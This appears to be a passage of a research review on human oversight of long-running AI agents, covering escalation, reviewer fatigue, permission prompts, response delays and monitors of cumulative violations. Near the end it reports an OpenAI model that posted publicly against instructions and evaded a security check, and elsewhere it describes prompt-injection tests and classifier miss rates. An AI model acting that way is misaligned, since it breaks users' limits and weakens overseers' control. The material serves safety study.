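A second check can remove many false alarms before they reach a person. If it removes 90% of the false alarms in the example and keeps 95% of the real ones, about 100 false alarms and 86 real ones remain. This works only if the second check can distinguish the steps that the first one confused.

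Teams also need to agree on what counts as a false alarm. Pochampally had three computer-science students label 156 situations by whether the agent should act, ask permission, ask for a fact or refuse. All three agreed on only 79. *LHAW* offers a more objective test for missing information. It removes a detail from a task, runs agents on what remains and checks whether the results change. If the agents succeed anyway, the gap was benign, and asking about it would have been an unnecessary interruption. Researchers can run a benchmark task many times to test this, but a company that runs a billing migration once can't repeat it to find out which questions mattered.

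To determine how far escalation can be trusted, researchers would have to run current agents on hours-long tasks with known errors, including errors the agents made themselves. For each trigger, they would need to measure what share of the errors it flags to a person in time and how many false alarms it raises.

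## Do people catch the errors they are shown?

A reviewer may approve faulty work even when a trigger fires at the right moment or a checkpoint falls just after a mistake. The error still counts as covered because it reached someone who could have fixed it. The number of errors people correct therefore depends on both coverage and the catch rate, which is the share of the errors they are shown that they notice.

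The square-root formula for spacing reviews assumed a catch rate of 100%. Suppose instead that a reviewer notices an error with probability q, and has a fresh chance at each later review. The error then lasts an average of (1 − q)/q further intervals, on top of the half interval before the first review. With e, c and r as before (the error rate, the cost of a review and the cost of redoing a step), the best interval becomes:

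k = √(c/(e·r·(1/q − 1/2)))

If reviewers catch 50% of the errors they are shown, the best interval in the earlier example shortens from 77 steps to 45, and the combined overhead of reviews and rework rises from 1.55 to 2.68 seconds per step. More frequent review helps only if reviewers stay equally careful. It also won't catch errors that a reviewer would miss every time, for example because they don't know that some customers pay fractions of a cent.

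### One dangerous command among the prompts

The largest experiment on this question comes from Anthropic, which hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran whatever the tester chose.

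The testers rejected the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier, which checks Claude Code's actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

A tester reviewing everything the classifier allowed would have raised the total from 937 to 943. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

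That decline looks like fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when each tester saw the dangerous prompt. If it didn't, the testers who saw it late may mostly have been people who clicked quickly and had been careless from the start.

Anthropic was evaluating its own product and published the results in the announcement that made auto mode the default. Commands that look clearly dangerous suit a classifier built to block destructive actions. The testers had no project of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than a developer whose database was at stake, though that developer may be in more of a hurry. Anthropic doesn't report how often testers rejected harmless commands, so we can't tell from the experiment how well they distinguished harmless commands from dangerous ones.

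The main limitation for scheduled review is that permission prompts are approval gates rather than milestone reviews. In the formative study by Zhou and colleagues, participants identified the agent's error in 35 of 40 trials (87.5%). They knew what result they wanted and, since every trial contained an error, may have come to expect one. The gap between 13.6% and 87.5% is too large to ignore, but the tasks differ in too many ways to show how much better milestone reviews are.

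### What approval rates reveal

In ordinary use, Claude Code users approve nearly all permission prompts. Anthropic reported an acceptance rate of 93% in March 2026 and 97% in August. It sees this as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests because they get so many.

An approval rate alone can't show whether people pay attention to the prompts. If only one prompt in a hundred deserves a refusal, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99%. The steps people take to avoid prompts are better evidence. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. About half of active command-line users have written rules that approve some shell commands in advance, many broad enough to let almost any program run.

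Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, 13 times the rate for permission prompts. This is encouraging for scheduled checkpoints such as plan approval, because people do use a stop that comes before the work and shows the whole approach. But a user may reject a sound plan because they prefer a different design, want more detail or have changed their mind after seeing what the task involves. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) draws on 18 interviews and 115 survey responses to recommend that products distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting an entire approach.

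Rejections also stop some errors by chance. Someone who turned down 39% of plans at random would stop 39% of the faulty ones. To measure detection, researchers would have to plant errors in some plans and compare the rejection rates for the faulty and sound plans.

### Auto mode beyond the experiment

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

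Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes production changes personally, and those who do so put riskier work into manual sessions. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, and Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates. If the safety systems flagged one manual session in 1,000 and three auto mode sessions in 1,000, serious harm would occur about 6 times per 100,000 manual sessions and about 7 times per 100,000 auto mode sessions, so auto mode would have the higher rate.

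Two outside firms tested the classifier against attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, and it also improved on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios, ten times each, that used hidden instructions to try to take over the agent. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks off, so there were few successful attacks for auto mode to prevent. Neither test included human reviewers for comparison.

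Harm is harder to spot when the command looks ordinary. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. With auto mode on, 62.7% of these tasks ended in harm. The researchers used an agent and a classifier model from other companies, so the result doesn't measure the product as Anthropic ships it, and it doesn't contradict the 89% for obviously dangerous commands. They also cite Anthropic's own finding that its classifier misses 17% of real overreaching actions. A person who saw only the harmless-looking command would probably have approved it too.

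### Independent evidence on reviewers

Yan's experiment, which Salerno and colleagues summarise, is the nearest independent counterpart to the tester experiment. In it, 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Some were asked to approve each action, some relied on automated review, and some wrote policies in advance about which consequences to allow. People explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped the agent's authority. The policies blocked less overreach than either alternative, which suggests that a list of approval gates may not be enough to prevent it.

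People who are careful in one kind of review aren't necessarily careful in another. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference that could easily be chance. It was higher among developers who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice (70%) than among those who didn't (43%).

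These are self-reports, and approving a harmless type of action without checking it may be sensible. Still, 21% of the developers who answered the question said they often approved requests to read passwords or other sensitive files without checking them. The survey supports separating evidence on prompts from evidence on reviews of finished work, since the same person can treat the two very differently.

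Reviews of finished work may also become less thorough with repetition. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed coding agents' pull requests (proposed code changes awaiting a decision). Between the first and last tenths of their reviews, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and comments on particular lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. In the same projects, approval of human-written code fell over the same months, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient about all code.

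Yu and colleagues think habituation fits this pattern best, because reviewers who approved more also tended to comment less. But the agents received updates during the seven months, and if their code improved, it would deserve more approvals and fewer comments. The data include no measure of code quality, so they can't show that reviewers missed more errors. Even the last reviews ended in approval less than half the time, whereas people accept permission prompts almost automatically. Many of the other reviews, though, ended in a comment rather than a refusal.

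### When each escalation uses up attention

If people tire of reviewing, a system can become less safe by asking for help more often. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this with a reviewer who can handle C escalations before tiring. The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action at escalation number n is:

max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

If C is 25, the reviewer catches all dangerous actions up to the 25th escalation, half at the 50th, and a fifth from the 65th onwards.

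Turan applied the model to 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as installing a package or deleting a folder. Fixed rules assigned risk scores to the clear cases, and a language model scored the rest. The system escalated every action that scored at or above a threshold, and Turan varied the threshold to find the escalation rate that let the fewest dangerous actions through.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions that got through at that rate | Dangerous actions that got through when the system escalated everything |
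|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Once the reviewer is past capacity, each additional escalation lowers the catch rate for every later dangerous action by two percentage points. If the catch rate is 60% and five dangerous actions are still to come, one more escalation reduces the expected number of later catches by 0.1. Escalating an action is therefore worthwhile only if it has at least a 17% chance of being dangerous, since 0.17 × 0.6 is about 0.1.

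An attacker can exploit reviewer fatigue by hiding a malicious action among routine ones. In Turan's simulation, an attack that came after only 50 routine actions got through 40% of the time when the system escalated 88% of them. With a system that escalated 26%, the reviewer didn't tire until about 100 routine actions.

Turan assumed the fatigue curve, so the model shows what fatigue of this kind would do but is no evidence that people tire this way. Turan says the advantage of escalating less follows directly from that assumption. Turan also chose the labels for the 125 actions, and three reviewers simulated by a language model agreed only moderately about which actions were risky. Two-thirds of the actions were dangerous, a far higher share than in ordinary agent work, so the percentages in the table don't carry over to real runs. The model also leaves out recovery, although an engineer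 who answers ten questions today is presumably rested tomorrow.

In the model, the reviewer catches every error at first, whereas Anthropic's testers rejected only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. If fatigue caused the entire later fall to 5%, it explains 12 percentage points of the commands they missed, but they were already missing about 83% at the start. Asking for approval less often might prevent the decline, but it wouldn't fix whatever made people approve most of the dangerous commands while they were still fresh.

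### Rare calls to a person who has lost track

Escalation by exception avoids the long stream of prompts, but a person who is seldom needed has different problems. One is the difficulty of staying vigilant for something that rarely happens. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved round a blank clock face in equal steps and occasionally made a double jump. Within half an hour they were missing more of the double jumps. This matters most for user interruptions, because the person has to notice the problem, whereas software does the watching when an agent asks a question or a monitor raises an alert.

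Even a perfect alert can reach someone who has lost situation awareness, meaning they no longer know what the process is doing, why, or what will happen next. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this in 1995 by giving people a computer adviser for navigation decisions and then making it fail. After it failed, people who had left the decisions entirely to the computer took longer to decide than people who had been deciding without its help.

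Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) draw the same lesson in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* from research on automation and on drivers taking over from self-driving cars. They warn that someone who supervises a competent system and steps in only on request tends to become slow and disengaged, and to approve by reflex. They see the handover as the main risk of this arrangement.

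Suppose the engineer in the billing job has spent 75 minutes on other work when the agent asks whether to treat invoices without a currency as dollars. If she has forgotten that the archive includes a European subsidiary, she could easily answer "yes", which would be wrong. Scheduled reviews would have kept her more familiar with the data, much the same advantage that Billings saw in asking pilots for consent. Without them, the agent has to tell her, as part of the question, which invoices are affected, what it has already tried, and what later work will depend on her answer.

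These experiments used clocks and navigation problems. Unlike a driver on a motorway, an engineer can usually pause a coding agent while she catches up, so she may respond late more often than she answers wrongly. If she answers without catching up, her answer will be both late and wrong.

### What a reviewer has to see

Permission prompts fail partly because they sometimes give users too little information. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of agents damaging, deleting or leaking files, or of flaws that would let them do so. Failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't give enough information for a sound decision (some reports had both problems). Public reports leave out the runs that went well, so these counts don't measure how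 risky automatic approval is.

The uninformative prompts show a command without explaining what it will do. In one example, a user asked OpenAI's Codex to replace a single word in a file and had to approve a dense script with a check, a substitution and a search. Short commands can be just as hard to judge. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code the file contains.

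Wu and colleagues tested how much it helps an approver to see a command's effects when the harm is hidden. They gave each dangerous task a safe twin with the same request and the same command, so that only the tool's code differed. A language model acting as the approver blocked 61.8% of the safe twins when it read the whole conversation but not the effects. The researchers then ran each command in an isolated copy of the project and gave the approver a short report of what had changed. With the report, it blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and only 1.0% of the safe twins. The gain may differ for people, but no reviewer can tell two identical commands apart without seeing what they do.

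The engineer wouldn't spot the rounding rule from its effects alone, because rounding to whole cents looks normal. She needs something to compare the changes with, such as the original invoices or the customers' pricing terms, and a batch small enough to read. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 55% of developers said large changes or changes across several files were difficult to review, and 51% had difficulty spotting problems in code that looked plausible.

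Hsu and colleagues propose a test of whether reviewers are paying attention. A team periodically inserts a proposed action that is wrong but harmless, intercepts it before it can run, and records whether the reviewer objects. They also suggest measuring how long people take to approve proposals and how often they edit or reject them. If approvals are reflexive, they would classify the agent as one that works on its own and asks for help, however it is configured.

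The same method could show how permission prompts, milestone reviews and rare escalations compare. Researchers would plant the same errors at all three kinds of stop, in long tasks that people care about, and randomize how many stops came before each error. They would need to count wrong rejections as well as catches. Distinguishing a catch rate of 50% from one of 60% would take roughly 390 planted errors for each kind of stop, which is more than a single team can manage. If a team plants 20 errors and its reviewers catch 10, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%. But 20 errors would be enough to detect a catch rate as low as the one Anthropic measured.

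## When does a person's answer come too late?

A correct answer can arrive after the agent has worked for an hour from a wrong assumption or sent the wrong invoices. How late it arrives depends on the detection delay, which is the time from the error to the stop that reveals it, and the response delay, which is the time from that stop to the person's answer.

If reviews happen at regular intervals and the reviewer notices each error at the first opportunity, the detection delay averages half an interval and never exceeds a whole one. A trigger may stop the run within a minute, but if it never fires, the error lasts until someone finds it another way.

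Suppose triggers catch 60% of the errors in a three-hour job two minutes after they occur, and the other 40% are found only at the end, 90 minutes late on average. The mean delay is about 37 minutes, somewhat longer than the 30 minutes with hourly reviews. Using both triggers and hourly reviews reduces the mean to about 13 minutes. If a mistake becomes permanent after an hour, the mean matters less than the share of errors still undetected by then. That share is about 27% with triggers alone and zero with hourly reviews by a perfect reviewer.

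### When missing information arrives late

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues at PwC (2026) measured how quickly an answer loses its value. They took 84 tasks from the LHAW study, each missing a detail from its instructions, and supplied the detail in a message partway through the run, for example, "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The agents couldn't ask for the detail, so the experiment tests the timing of an answer separately from the agent's ability to notice a gap.

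The message arrived 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through the run, measured against the average length of the same model's runs with full instructions. In other runs, the agent had the detail from the start or never received it. Four models made three attempts per condition, for a total of over 6,000 runs. The table shows the share of task-model pairs for which at least one of the three attempts succeeded.

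| Benchmark | Missing information | From the start | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | Goal | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| MCP-Atlas | Input | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Goal | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Input | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Constraint | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

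MCP-Atlas tests the use of software tools in runs of 6 to 20 actions, and SWE-Bench Pro tests code repair in runs of up to 121 actions. "Goal" means what the agent should deliver, "input" means where to find the data, and "constraint" means a rule the result must obey.

On MCP-Atlas, information about the goal helped almost as much 10% of the way through a task as at the start, but it no longer helped by 70%, when success had already fallen to 0.39. In one task, the user wanted a spreadsheet file. Agents that learned this at 10% produced one from the start. When they learned it at 50%, two of three models had to discard three to five actions, and by 90% all three had finished in the wrong format.

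Information about inputs lost its value more slowly, partly because an agent that doesn't know which table holds the customer records can search for it. Gulati and colleagues conclude that this information stays useful until about halfway through the run. The evidence for this is thin on MCP-Atlas, where the result was 0.36 with information given at the halfway point and 0.33 with none, a difference of about one case in 28. The benefit at that point is clearer on SWE-Bench Pro.

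According to the paper's abstract, any kind of clarification after the midpoint also leaves agents worse off than no clarification. The detailed results contradict this. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents that learned of a constraint at the 90% point succeeded in 68% of cases, compared with 56% for those that never learned of it, and late information about goals and inputs helped too. The largest drop below the no-clarification baseline at the 90% point was about two cases, for inputs on MCP-Atlas.

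Late information can do harm. In an office task, agents learned halfway through that a budget report should give all figures in thousands. They rescaled the figures they had already written, and some introduced rounding errors that hurt their results more than ignoring the rule would have.

SWE-Bench Pro may also make late answers look better than they are. A fully informed agent finished some of its tasks in a single action, so the message "at 90%" arrived at the same time as the one "at 10%". Another problem is that the sample sizes add up to 88 cases, although 18 tasks and three models make only 54, so some tasks probably count under more than one kind of information. The goal result on MCP-Atlas rests on only 18 cases, of which 14 succeeded with the earliest message and 7 with the latest. On a third benchmark, TheAgentCompany, agents succeeded so rarely even with full instructions that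 timing made little visible difference.

Success rates also don't measure the work that a late answer wastes. On TheAgentCompany, when the message came 10% of the way through a run, all the actions the agent had already taken also appeared in the fully informed runs. When it came 90% of the way through, 22% of the earlier actions did not. That 22% is an upper limit on waste, since an agent may learn something useful from an action it didn't strictly need.

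Gulati and colleagues attribute the decline to how far the agent has committed itself. If a share C of its actions depends on the missing detail and nobody can undo them, the answer keeps at most 1 − C of its original value. The billing team can restore a saved copy, so a late answer about currencies would delay the work but not necessarily ruin the result.

### Settling goals before the work reveals the gaps

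Agents that decide for themselves when to ask the user a question rarely ask early. Gulati and colleagues gave three models a tool for asking the user, warned them that the task might lack critical information, and ran each model 100 times on tasks from TheAgentCompany. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and its first question came on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

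Both averages are far past the 10% mark, where goal information was most useful on MCP-Atlas. But on TheAgentCompany, where the models asked their questions, goal information didn't help even at 10% (0.11, against 0.12 with none), so the sessions don't show that earlier questions would have led to more successes. Claude succeeded in 11% of its sessions and GPT-5.2 in 3%, although Claude asked later and less often. The study covers seven tasks and models from 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

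Telling agents to ask everything at the start wouldn't solve the problem, because agents in HiL-Bench found only 11% of the gaps from the written task alone. Questions about goals need early answers, but many questions about data can't arise until the agent has seen the data.

A team can reduce this conflict by changing the order of the work. In a three-hour job, the first 10% of the run ends at minute 18. The engineer can settle the goal when she approves the plan, for example by deciding whether the new system must reissue old invoices. The agent would then stop for questions after reading the old records and ask about the missing currencies before any work depended on them. Evenly spaced reviews don't do this, because the square-root rule treats all errors as equally serious and puts the first stop at minute 60.

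### Waiting, working on or guessing

Once the agent has asked, its design determines how much a slow reply matters. The simplest agents stop and wait. In *SemaClaw* (2026), a design for personal assistants, both permission requests and questions pause the run until the user replies. *A2H* also pauses the agent for permission requests and urgent questions, keeping it ready to continue. For other questions, the agent saves its state, shuts down and resumes when the reply arrives. Shutting down saves computing resources, but the task takes just as long.

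Other agents keep working on whatever doesn't depend on the answer. *Nexus* (2026), which describes software for running agents across several devices, gives the example of an agent retrieving a user's history while a confirmation request is open. The action that needs consent still has to wait. In *Speculative Interaction Agents* (2026), the model can reason and act continuously, and the system adds the user's replies to the model's context as they arrive.

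An agent can also keep looking for the answer while it waits for a reply. Wang and colleagues model agents that search records before asking, and they let an agent withdraw a pending question if a search succeeds. This lowers the cost of asking early, so the agent asks more. In one of their worked examples, the option to withdraw lowers the total cost from 3.60 to 3.55 but raises the chance that the person has to answer, from 50% to 75%.

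The remaining choice is to guess, which Wang and colleagues leave out of their model. Let D be the response delay, g the chance that the guess is right, and u the time it takes to undo a wrong one. Waiting loses D. Guessing loses nothing if the guess is right and D + u if it is wrong, so the expected loss is:

(1 − g) × (D + u)

Suppose the billing agent asks about the currencies at minute 75 and gets an answer at minute 105. If it waits, it loses 30 minutes. If it does 20 minutes of unrelated work in the meantime, it loses 10. If it assumes dollars, with an 80% chance of being right and 10 minutes to undo a mistake, it loses 8 minutes on average. Doing the unrelated work first and then guessing cuts the average loss to 4 minutes.

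By this calculation, guessing is better than stopping whenever the guess has more than a 25% chance of being right. But it assumes that the engineer eventually answers and that the agent can undo everything it built on the guess. If the question expires unanswered, the guess becomes final, and the run has a 20% chance of containing a silent error that the agent had recognised as a risk.

What a system does when a time limit expires matters more than how long the limit is. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for developers, shows an expense approval that can stay open for seven days without keeping an agent running. The system sends a reminder after 4 hours and escalates to a manager after 24 hours. If nobody answers by the deadline, the request fails. That default suits a payment, where doing nothing is safe. For a reversible choice in a coding job, it would usually be better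 for the agent to make a provisional guess and keep it on the list for the next review.

### Twenty agents and one engineer

Response delay also depends on how many other questions are waiting. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard result from queueing theory to people who review the work of AI systems. Let ρ be the share of the reviewer's time that the requests take up, m the average handling time, and c the standard deviation of the handling times divided by their average. If requests arrive at random, the average wait before the reviewer starts on one is:

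ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × m

For example, one engineer might answer questions from 20 agents. If each agent asks a question every two hours on average, at random times, she receives ten an hour. Each question takes her five minutes on average, with enough variation that c is 1. She is busy 50 minutes in every hour, so ρ is 5/6 and the first factor is 5. On average, a question waits 25 minutes before she starts on it, and the agent gets its answer after 30 minutes.

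| Agents | Share of the engineer's time | Average wait plus handling |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42% | 9 minutes |
| 15 | 63% | 13 minutes |
| 20 | 83% | 30 minutes |
| 22 | 92% | 60 minutes |
| 23 | 96% | 120 minutes |
| 24 | 100% | Grows without limit |

Two more agents double the delay, although they add only five minutes of work and the engineer has ten minutes free in each hour. She needs that slack because questions arrive unevenly, and she can't save idle minutes for when three arrive together.

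Answers also take longer when handling times vary. If every question took exactly five minutes, 20 agents would get their answers after 17.5 minutes on average. If nine in ten questions took two minutes and the tenth took 32, the average handling time would still be five minutes, but answers would take 58 minutes on average because each difficult question holds up the easy ones behind it.

The table assumes that agents keep asking questions at the same rate while earlier ones are open, as they might if they had other work. An agent that stops to wait can't ask anything else, which limits the queue. If each agent works for two hours on average, asks a question, and then stops until it has an answer, the delay is about 15 minutes for 20 agents and 17 minutes for 22, but the 20 agents are idle about 11% of the time.

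Most people are far from these numbers today. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that somewhat more than 10% of OpenAI Codex users manage three or more agents at once at some point in a week. With three agents at the same rates, an answer would take less than six minutes. For such users, a long delay is more likely to mean they are in a meeting or asleep. The queue becomes a problem for the heaviest users and for specialists who answer questions for a whole department.

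An overloaded reviewer may also become less careful. Bartolucci and Vivo show that when other work is waiting, the time spent checking one draft causes a greater loss, so a reviewer who wants to keep total losses down should let more drafts through unchecked. Their result concerns what would be rational, not how real reviewers behave. Checking fewer drafts can lengthen the queue, because missed errors come back as new work. If one in five of the engineer's answers were wrong and led to another question, her ten questions an hour would become 12.5, more than the 12 she can handle.

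### Batches and bursts

Scheduled stops avoid some of this by collecting questions into batches. Suppose six agents together ask three questions an hour. If the engineer answers each question as it comes, the average wait for an answer is about 7 minutes. If she answers them all in an hourly session, the average wait is about 43 minutes, with 30 spent waiting for the session to begin and about 13 while she works through the batch.

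The batch is much easier on the engineer. If she needs ten minutes to return to her own work after an interruption, three separate questions take up to 45 minutes of her hour, while a single session takes 25. Batching works best when agents have other work to do, because they lose little of the 43 minutes. An agent with nothing else to do, or one that has found invoices going to the wrong customers, needs to reach her sooner.

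Escalations can also arrive in bursts, because one fault in a shared system can stop many agents at once. If the password for the old database expires at two o'clock and stops 20 agents, the engineer has 100 minutes of questions to answer. The average agent waits more than 50 minutes, and an unrelated question that comes in at five past two waits behind them all. The basic queueing formula doesn't cover such bursts because it applies only when requests arrive independently. Software that groups requests with the same cause would let her answer all 20 in five minutes. Scheduled reviews can also pile up if every run starts at nine and stops for review at ten, but a team can prevent that by staggering the runs.

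When several questions are waiting, the most urgent isn't always the best one to answer first. In an example from Wang and colleagues, task A is the most urgent, but the AI has a 75% chance of finding its answer in the records. Task B is less urgent, and the AI has a 10% chance of finding its answer. If these are the only two tasks, the person should answer A. If a third task arrives whose answer the AI can't find, the person should start with B while the AI searches for A's answer, because the search will probably succeed and leave the person free to answer the third. Wang and colleagues prove that no score based on each task alone can always produce the right order.

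One proposed method estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. On 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, it cost 18% to 31% less on average than simple rules such as always asking. In another test, language-model agents chose suppliers and a script played the person. When the scripted person was available only a quarter of the time and searching was expensive, the method cost 11% less than a policy that ignored the queue, although the savings varied widely over the ten cases. When the person was always available and searching was still expensive, the two cost the same. So a team with a reachable reviewer and a few agents can probably do without such a method.

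### What an interruption costs

The ten minutes allowed for getting back to work is an assumption, and evidence from people who supervise agents is scarce. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people at a large technology company, nearly all of whom used agents several times a day. The participants found waits hard to plan around, because an agent might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour". Ten often watched the agent in case it went wrong, which felt like wasted time. Eleven switched to other work, and seven said they turned to their phones or social media. Those who left often stayed away longer than they intended and lost track of the task.

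Research on interruptions usually measures how long people take to resume the task they left. Pu and colleagues point out that people also have the burden of monitoring an agent while they do something else. This favours scheduled stops, which tell people when they can safely look away. Earlier studies cited by Pu and colleagues found that interruptions are least disruptive at natural breaks in a person's work. But an agent's milestones mark breaks in its own work, and may come while an engineer is in the middle of writing a sentence. A list of open questions that she can turn to at her next break would fit the finding better.

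Pu and colleagues also built a side panel that shows the agent's decisions while it works and lets the user discuss them. In a study with 16 people, participants spent less time away from the task when they had the panel, and noticed details they had failed to specify. They also reported a higher mental workload. The waits in this research lasted minutes, so the results can't show how hard it is to come back to a billing job after two hours in meetings.

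To compare how the patterns handle delay, researchers would need to give current agents tasks that last for hours, with known gaps and errors, and randomize when the person's answer arrives. They could deliver it immediately, after ten minutes, after an hour or at the next scheduled session, and have the agents stop, keep working or guess in the meantime. They would need to record the quality of the result, the amount of rework and how long each person took to return to what they were doing. They would also need much larger samples than Gulati and colleagues used. Reliably distinguishing a success rate of 0.68 from one of 0.56 takes about 250 independent cases in each condition, and their result for late constraints on SWE-Bench Pro comes from 31.

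## What happens when no single step looks wrong?

An engineer can answer all of an agent's questions promptly and sensibly and still get a result she would never have approved. Suppose she lets the billing agent test its conversion rules on real invoices, on condition that customers' names stay inside the company. In the first hour, the agent copies 500 invoices into a test file. In the second, it puts that file in a folder of samples with several others. In the third, it asks to send the folder to the outside contractor who maintains the payment software. The plan allows the agent to send samples to the contractor, so she agrees, and 500 customers' names leave the company.

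Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, call a violation cumulative if a reviewer can recognise it only by relating the proposed action to earlier steps. A local violation, such as a transfer to a forbidden recipient, is visible in the action itself.

Amounts can add up in the same way. If an approval gate covers credits above $100, an agent can issue 900 credits of $90 each without stopping for approval, and the company loses $81,000. A limit on the total would prevent this, but someone has to think to set one beforehand.

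In a cumulative violation, a reviewer could examine every step separately, make no mistakes, and still find nothing wrong. This differs from the case of 100 steps at 99%, where a reviewer could have found the error by carefully checking the step that contained it.

Better judgement about single steps can't fix this. Two runs can end with an identical request to send a folder to a contractor, even though the folder holds invented invoices in one run and real ones in the other. A person or classifier that sees only the request has to treat both runs alike. Approving both exposes the names on the real invoices, and refusing both blocks harmless work.

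### Following the data through a run

Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that keeps the missing history. It records each tool call and its actual effect, and never relies on the agent's description of what it did. When the agent writes a file, the monitor labels the file with the origins of everything the agent read to make it. If L(x) is the set of origins of x, then for a file made from k inputs:

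L(file) ⊇ L(input 1) ∪ … ∪ L(input k)

The sample folder is therefore labelled "real invoices", whatever its name. Before a consequential action, the monitor works out the combined effect, compares it with the user's original restriction, and returns a verdict of allowed, violation or unknown.

In a test with 80 cumulative violations, the monitor caught 69. It caught 48 without the links between files and their sources, 30 without the user's own restriction to compare with, and 16 without any memory of earlier steps. The drop from 69 to 16 shows how much judging one step at a time can miss. But the 80 cases were five scripted variants of each of 16 attacks, which the researchers designed to require history, so the test can't show how common such violations are in ordinary work.

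When the monitor could block actions, one agent carried out unauthorised actions in 6 of 120 attack runs, down from 52. The agent completed 100 of 120 legitimate tasks, down from 104. The monitor raised alerts at 5 of 120 legitimate checkpoints. At that rate, false alarms would outnumber real ones if violations were rare.

The method depends on a complete record. When part of the record was missing, the monitor caught 51 of the 80 violations, and blocking every "unknown" reduced the completion of legitimate tasks to 76.7%. Longer runs may cause another problem because the labels are deliberately cautious. A file inherits an origin even if none of that data ended up in it, so after a thousand steps, an agent that has read customer records may have passed the label to almost everything it has written. The agents in this test could take at most 15 actions, so the test did not cover runs of that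 length.

### OpenAI's long-running model

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model that OpenAI designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing problem in geometry. During limited, monitored use inside the company, it took unwanted actions that OpenAI had not caught in its evaluations before deployment.

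One incident occurred during a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the contest's rules asked for a submission on GitHub, a site for sharing code. After trying for about an hour, the model posted there. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. On another task, the model evaded a security check that had blocked it.

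OpenAI uses the evaded check to argue that each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve. The case is imperfect evidence for this claim because the model wrote, both in its comments to the user and in its reasoning, that it was avoiding the check. A monitor that read the reasoning behind a single step might have stopped it. The GitHub post is closer to a single-step violation, since posting publicly broke the instruction by itself.

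The account does show how greater persistence can weaken escalation. According to OpenAI, earlier models that ran into such restrictions stopped and returned to the user, which gave the user a chance to step in, even though nobody had designed this as a trigger. The new model often kept looking for another way.

OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the incidents into new evaluations. It had found that its models retained their instructions less well on long runs, so it trained this one to retain them better. It gave users a better view of what happened during a session. It also added a trajectory-level monitor, an automated reviewer that evaluates the whole sequence of steps so far. If the model appears to be bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user. The user then examines the run and can let it continue if the alarm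 was false.

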